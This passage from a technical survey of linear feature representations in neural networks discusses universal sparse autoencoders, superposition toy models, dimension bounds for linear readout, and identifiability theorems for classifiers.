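Sparse autoencoders can compare directions that don't lie along single units. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one for three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on class labels). Each model has its own encoder and dictionary of directions, but all three share a list of 6,144 strengths. At each training step, the method computes the strengths from one randomly chosen model's activations and uses them to reconstruct the activations of all three. Each strength therefore has to be useful for every model, although its direction differs between models.

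This training imposes the alignment, so shared entries in the list are unsurprising. How often the models activate them together is more informative. For roughly the 100 entries that contributed most to the reconstruction, when one model activated an entry, all three did so more than half the time. The overall rate was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. Some entries were active almost only for DINOv2, including several that respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point.

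Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders trained on each model alone. They paired the directions one to one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine was above 0.5. By this measure, 23% of directions matched for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT. Random vectors with the same mean and variance as the dictionary gave 0%, so the matches are not due to chance. But the method might not find the same directions twice even in a single model, so these figures should be compared with the match rate between two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts. If that rate were 40%, for example, the ViT's 38% would be about as high as one could expect.

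They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal, because the number of times an entry was active in all three models correlated with its contribution to the reconstruction (r = 0.63). Part of this correlation probably results from how the two quantities are measured. An entry that is active on many images has more chances to be active in all three models at once, and it also has a higher average strength, which they use to measure importance.

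*Towards Universality* (2024) comes closest to a comparison with a recurrent network. It used sparse autoencoders to measure how similar the features of a Transformer and a Mamba language model are. Researchers can compare these features directly because both models can process the same text. The paper also compared the models' circuits and found a similar structure, with some differences.

The group argument also applies to dictionaries. Yao and colleagues point out that rotating the activations doesn't change an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but stretching them does. Two networks related by an invertible linear map could produce different dictionaries, because stretching changes how heavily the loss weights errors in each direction. A low match between dictionaries is therefore weak evidence against shared linear features.

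### How independent the evidence is

Finding linear features in CNNs, recurrent networks and GANs amounts to fewer than three independent confirmations, because most GAN generators are convolutional and so share a CNN's preference for local features and its privileged basis. In *Rosetta Neurons*, six of the eight models are mainly convolutional, including all three generators. Matches with the two vision transformers are therefore more informative than those between a ResNet-50 and a GAN.

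Most of the networks also share training data. Six of the eight models in *Rosetta Neurons* learned from ImageNet, and so did all four networks of Li and colleagues. The shared concepts could therefore partly reflect the choice of photographs in one dataset, although *Rosetta Neurons* presents them as inherent in the natural world. StyleGAN2, which learned from pictures of cats or horses, and the ResNet-50 trained on captioned images from the web help to test this because they did not learn from ImageNet.

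Shared labels seem to matter less, at least in early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 images labeled only as animal or object, and others on images with half of the labels replaced at random. The first half of each network's layers could replace those of a normally trained network without making it perform worse, except when they came from a network trained on completely random labels.

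Some GAN directions also depend on a CNN by construction. InterFaceGAN's labels came from a ResNet-50, so its directions could inherit that network's mistakes.

Recurrent networks provide more independent evidence, since they mostly learn from text and have a different architecture, but this evidence supports only the claim that each kind of network has some linear features. None of the direct comparisons above includes an LSTM or a GRU. A sentiment direction in a network that processes reviews cannot be correlated with a smile direction in one that generates faces, because the two networks share no inputs. A recurrent network that processed images row by row could be compared with a CNN trained on the same images, to test whether the two share specific features as well as a general way of storing them.

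Correlations between units, stitching layers, regressions and dictionaries all measure linear relations, so agreement between them does not amount to four separate tests of linearity. Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations between two units, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, but this check covers only single units in early layers. If two networks shared a feature that neither stored along a direction, most of these methods would either miss it or, as with two onion codes, show a good linear match without revealing that the feature was nonlinear.

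## Theories of why training produces linear directions

The usual training losses contain no term for storing features as directions, so researchers have proposed other explanations for why directions appear. These theories are based on how a layer processes its input, how many features fit into a layer, and what a classifier has to learn. They rest on different assumptions and cover different networks.

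### Directions are easy for the next layer to read

A typical unit computes ReLU(w · a + b), where a is the previous layer's activations. If a feature has a direction, some choice of w makes w · a rise and fall with the feature, so the unit can use the feature directly. Elhage and colleagues call such features linearly accessible and give two more reasons to expect directions. First, a unit that compares its input with a template responds more strongly to closer matches, so units naturally produce graded values. Second, a layer that has learned to respond to a direction can respond the same way on unfamiliar inputs, which may let the network learn from less data.

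This argument covers every layer that begins with a linear map, including convolutions, the gates of an LSTM and the first layer of most generators. But it shows only that directions are convenient. For example, if a feature is the absolute value of an activation a, no dot product returns |a|, but one unit can compute ReLU(a), another can compute ReLU(−a), and the next layer can add the two. Retrieving the feature then takes one extra layer. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can store features nonlinearly and retrieve them over several layers. Their view that this is generally inefficient is an intuition, and Lee and colleagues call the idea that networks tend to use retrieval that takes little computation largely speculative. The extra computation may also matter less in a recurrent network, which has many steps in which to retrieve what it stored, as the GRUs with the onion code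 do.

A feature that can be read linearly also can't always be changed by adding a fixed vector. Suppose two units have the activations (f, f²), where f is the strength of a feature. The dot product of the activations with (1, 0) is exactly f. But raising f from 1 to 2 changes the activations by (1, 3), and raising it from 2 to 3 changes them by (1, 5), so no fixed vector works for both changes. The argument from linear access is therefore a reason to expect linear probes to work, but not edits that add a fixed vector.

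A plain sum of word vectors also can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a solution in which the network stores Px + Qy, where x describes the subject, y describes the object, and P and Q are fixed matrices. If P and Q are random rotations, linear readings can still approximately recover x and y.

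Each noun now has two directions, one for each role, and a search without labels would probably list them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that this could explain why the best vector for predicting a feature is sometimes not the best one for steering. A probe might combine the two directions in equal parts while the later layers respond mostly to one of them. They present this as a plausible mechanism that nobody has demonstrated in a trained network.

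### Three features in two dimensions

Linear storage seems to have an obvious limit, because a space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues studied what happens beyond this limit in a toy model that compresses m feature values into d < m numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the compressed version, x′ is the reconstruction, and b is a learned offset. Column Wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

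Three equally important features fit into two dimensions as the corners of an equilateral triangle: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. With b = 0, the model gives the following results.

| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
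| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, it lowers the other two readings, and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the output is perfect. When two are present, they weaken each other, and the weaker one can disappear. When all three are present, they cancel out.

The triangle is a good way to store three features if they rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to store two features at right angles and always output p for the third, which has an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error when p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048. At p = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25.

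The ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum is over all ordered pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. If every feature has importance 1, leaving out one of the three costs 1, while the triangle costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Shortening the triangle's vectors can reduce its cost to 1 but no further, so a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

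Trained models behave as this analysis suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

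The toy model answers an objection to linear storage by showing that a network with fewer dimensions than features can still store them as directions if the features are rare. It can't explain why networks use directions, because its equation h = Wx already makes the storage linear. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" which of the toy model's properties carry over to real networks.

The model also doesn't apply to a GAN's latent code, because training cannot change the Gaussian distribution of the codes. The model predicts that a network will put features that tend to occur together at right angles if there is room, and PGGAN's overlapping directions for age and gender therefore don't contradict it.

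### How many dimensions linear reading requires

In February 2026, Garg and colleagues proved bounds on how many features a layer can hold if a dot product must be able to read each one. The bounds involve four quantities: the number of features m, the number of dimensions d, the largest number of features k that are active in any one input, and the largest allowed reading error ε. The activations are Az, where z is the list of feature values, each between −1 and 1, and column aᵢ of the matrix A is the vector that writes feature i. Another vector, bᵢ, reads the feature. The requirement is

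|bᵢ · Az − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature and every z with at most k nonzero values.

They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough and that a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The lower bound requires ε > √5 k^(3/2)/√m, which is a mild condition when there are many features.

The k² factor comes from adding up interference between features. Suppose each feature has its own unit vector, used for both reading and writing. If every pair of vectors has a dot product smaller than ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by less than ε in total. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d, so getting them below ε/k takes more than k²/ε² dimensions. The log m factor comes from the largest of many dot products being bigger than the typical one.

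The lower bound is harder to prove because the reading and writing vectors may differ. Garg and colleagues use a theorem that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. They apply it to every large subset of the features to show that some feature receives interference from many others at once.

According to the upper bound, squaring the number of features requires only about twice as many dimensions, whereas doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many. The number of features in a single picture or sentence is therefore the main limit on a layer. In the scheme with P and Q, giving each noun two directions requires few extra dimensions, but storing two nouns at once doubles k.

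These bounds can't be used to calculate how many features fit into, for example, a 512-channel layer, because the constants are unknown. They also require accurate readings for every combination of k features, including the least favourable. If ten features are active along random directions in 512 dimensions, their interference partly cancels and typically changes a reading by about √(10/512) = 0.14. If all ten overlaps had the typical size and the same sign, the change would be 0.44. A network trained to do well on average can tolerate rare failures, so it may store more features than the bounds suggest.

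Nonlinear reading needs far fewer dimensions. According to a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from a few measurements, the number needed is proportional to only k log(m/k). In the triangle, the three vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged, as with (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5). A nonlinear procedure that chooses the non-negative list with the smallest sum would correctly recover (1, 1, 0), whereas the toy model's output was (0.5, 0.5, 0).

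Activations can therefore be an exact sum of feature vectors even when dot products can't read the features accurately. Garg and colleagues point out that researchers, including Elhage and colleagues, have often treated these two properties as equivalent. Garg and colleagues also found that giving each probe an offset and an activation function doesn't significantly increase the number of features that can be read accurately, so much the same limit applies to the units of an ordinary next layer.

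### What a classifier has to recover

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, derive linearity from the task that the network learns. They suppose that a list of underlying factors z, such as the size and position of an object, determines each image x. They prove that under certain conditions a classifier's last layer before the output must be a linear function of z. This kind of result is called an identifiability theorem. It assumes the following:

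1. The factors form a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a unit vector v(c), and the probability density of its factors is proportional to exp(κ v(c) · z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster around v(c).
2. All classes are equally common, and the differences between their vectors span all d dimensions.
3. Different factors always produce different images, and the image changes continuously with the factors.
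4. The network f can be any continuous function with d outputs. A linear classifier with weights w(c) reads these outputs, and training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

The proof compares the true odds of two classes with the network's odds. Because the classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the true log odds of class c against class c′ as κ(v(c) − v(c′)) · z. The network's log odds are β(w(c) − w(c′)) · f(x), where β is a learned scale. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities are correct, so

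β(w(c) − w(c′)) · f(x) = κ(v(c) − v(c′)) · z.

There is one such equation for each pair of classes. Since the differences between the class vectors span the whole space, the equations determine z, and f(x) must equal Mz for some fixed invertible matrix M. The steps from factors to pixels and from pixels to activations can both be highly nonlinear, but the second undoes the first up to M.

The right side of the equation is linear because the first assumption makes the log odds linear in the factors, and the left side is linear because the network ends in a linear classifier. If the log odds of some class were instead proportional to s³, where s is the size of an object, the same reasoning would give s³ a direction in the last layer, and s would lie along a curve. The theorem therefore implies that networks linearly represent whatever quantities make the log odds linear. Whether people have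 names for those quantities is an empirical question.

Every factor also has to affect the classes. If lamps in the background are unrelated to the class, the differences between class vectors have no component along the lamp factor, and the theorem does not cover that factor. These differences can span d dimensions only if there are at least d + 1 classes, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot satisfy the second assumption for the 2,048 outputs of ResNet-50.

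A related result needs no assumptions about factors. If two classifiers give the same probabilities for every image, their log odds are also equal, and each classifier's log odds are a linear function of its last layer. If each classifier's output weights span its last layer, a linear map relates the two layers. Reizinger and colleagues credit Roeder and colleagues (2020) with proving that models trained to discriminate between answers converge to linearly related representations. This helps explain why researchers can match the last layers of different classifiers.

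Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for one kind of training without class labels, in which the network treats each training image as its own class and learns to recognise altered copies of it. In simulations, class labels gave better recovery than per-image labels in all but one setting.

### How well trained classifiers fit the theorem

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data that met its assumptions. They used 1,000 samples and measured how much of the variation in the true factors a linear map from the network's outputs could explain. With 100 classes, the map explained 99.8% for 5 factors, 97.2% for 10 and 82.1% for 20. With 5 factors in much tighter clusters, it explained only 65.5%. When they changed the shape of the clusters, which violates the assumptions, it explained 99.6% for one shape and 85.4% for another. Real photographs surely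 vary in more than 20 ways, and these results show that training on a limited sample can leave a network far from the theorem's ideal solution even when the assumptions hold.

They then trained a ResNet-18 to predict the category of objects in pictures whose other properties were known. The table gives the correlations between some of those properties and linear predictions of them.

| Dataset and property | From pixels | From ResNet-18 |
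|---|---|---|
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, x position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Real MPI 3D, x position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Real MPI 3D, y position | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.78 |

All of these properties were easier to read from the network than from the pixels, although some correlations were well below 1. Reizinger and colleagues left out periodic properties such as orientation, which may lie on a curve. They also report no results for an untrained ResNet-18, so the architecture may account for part of the improvement.

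For the test on real photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked how ImageNet pictures differ from the typical picture, for example by being darker. They fitted linear classifiers to the second-to-last layer's activations in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet's class labels. They used 70% of the pictures for fitting and the other 30% for testing. Some attributes applied to fewer than 1% of pictures, so they resampled both sets to make guessing correct half of the time, and repeated the procedure ten times. They did the same with raw pixels and with untrained versions of both networks. Testing 17 attributes in each of these five cases required 85 tests, so they lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/85.

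Most attributes could be predicted from the trained networks significantly better than chance. Accuracy was slightly higher for ResNet-50 than for the transformer, possibly because its layer has 2,048 units and the transformer's has 768. Some attributes, such as "darker" and "brighter", could also be predicted from pixels or from untrained networks, so those results provide little evidence about the effects of training.

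This is a weak test of the theorem. An exact linear map would let a regression recover the factors without error, but even 55% accuracy could pass the test if it varied little between repetitions. The ten repetitions reuse the same pictures, so they aren't independent, and the significance test probably overstates the certainty of small effects. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the marked attributes are unlikely to be the true factors and that the results provide only some support for the theory on real data. A yes-or-no mark such as "darker" may be a poor substitute for a continuous factor, so low accuracy wouldn't refute the theorem either.

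### From identifiability to superposition

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use the theorem as the first of three steps in a broader account. In this step, training makes the activations a linear function of the factors. In the second, the network represents more factors than it has units, so the factors' directions overlap. Sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, then recovers the individual factors. The third step is to measure whether people can interpret the result.

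They illustrate the first step with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and the two together. In a vision transformer, the sum of the activation vectors for the elephant and the ball pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the combined picture. Across ten such examples, this similarity was significantly higher than the similarity between the two single objects, but it was not when computed on pixels. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the average of the two vectors would score the same as their sum. A CNN that averages its activations over the grid could produce roughly this average just because each object fills part of the picture.

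The assumptions behind the first two steps don't yet match. The theorem assumes as many units as factors, but superposition requires fewer. The theorem also assumes that the factors lie on a sphere and are usually all nonzero, but sparse coding requires most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues list both mismatches as limitations.

The equation for the log odds suggests a partial fix. If the classes depended on only 100 combinations of 1,000 factors, a layer with 100 units could satisfy the equation by storing a linear function of those combinations. But the choice of classes would then determine which combinations the layer stored, and sparse coding might not be able to recover the individual factors from them. For example, a classifier could discard information that separates two factors if no class depended on it.

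### Last layers, middle layers and generators

Lee and colleagues describe counterparts to the classifier theorem for language models, proved by Park and colleagues (2024) and Jiang and colleagues (2024). These proofs apply to models that choose the next word by taking dot products between a final activation vector and a vector for each possible word. They treat concepts differently from Reizinger's proof, but they also cover only the last layer. This form of output does not depend on how the model computes the final vector, so it fits an LSTM language model as well as a transformer.

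A theory based on the next word's probabilities doesn't explain why an LSTM stores the subject's grammatical number along a direction even at words where the number hardly affects what comes next. It also doesn't explain the line of fixed points in recurrent networks that classify reviews, since only the final state feeds the classifier. The argument from linear access covers both cases because the recurrent weights multiply the state at every step, but it isn't a proof.

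None of these theorems applies to a GAN generator, whose last layer produces pixels instead of class probabilities. A discriminator trained with cross-entropy does classify, but only into real and generated images. That gives a single equation for the log odds, which could fix one direction at most. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists no theorem for generators, but it mainly covers language models, so someone may have proved one elsewhere.

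The remaining argument for generators is linear access, which is strongest for StyleGAN's W space. Each layer receives w through a linear map, so training can arrange W to suit those layers. For Z, training can change only how the generator uses the codes, not how they are arranged. SeFa's algebra doesn't explain why some directions correspond to nameable features, because it holds for random directions too.

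The theorems don't cover middle layers either, although Lee and colleagues report that the strongest evidence for linear features in language models comes from these layers. The successful Othello probes used the fourth of seven layers. In a 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for six kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy and refusal, worked best at the fifteenth layer. Researchers have found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones. Lee and colleagues consider this an open problem.

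The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the theorems guarantee directions only for features that affect the output. A network can use a feature in its middle layers but not in its last ones, as AlphaZero may do with threats. ResNet-50's classes, by contrast, are its output, and they became easier to read towards the last layer. A feature's effect on the output would therefore explain why some features fade in late layers, but not why those features lie along directions in the middle layers.

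A theory should also predict which features get directions. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that compared relations between words in two language models. Relations tended to have a linear form when the words often appeared together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do, but not when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. This is so far only a correlation. One could test whether appearing together causes linearity in CNNs by training several networks on image collections that differ only in how often two features appear together.
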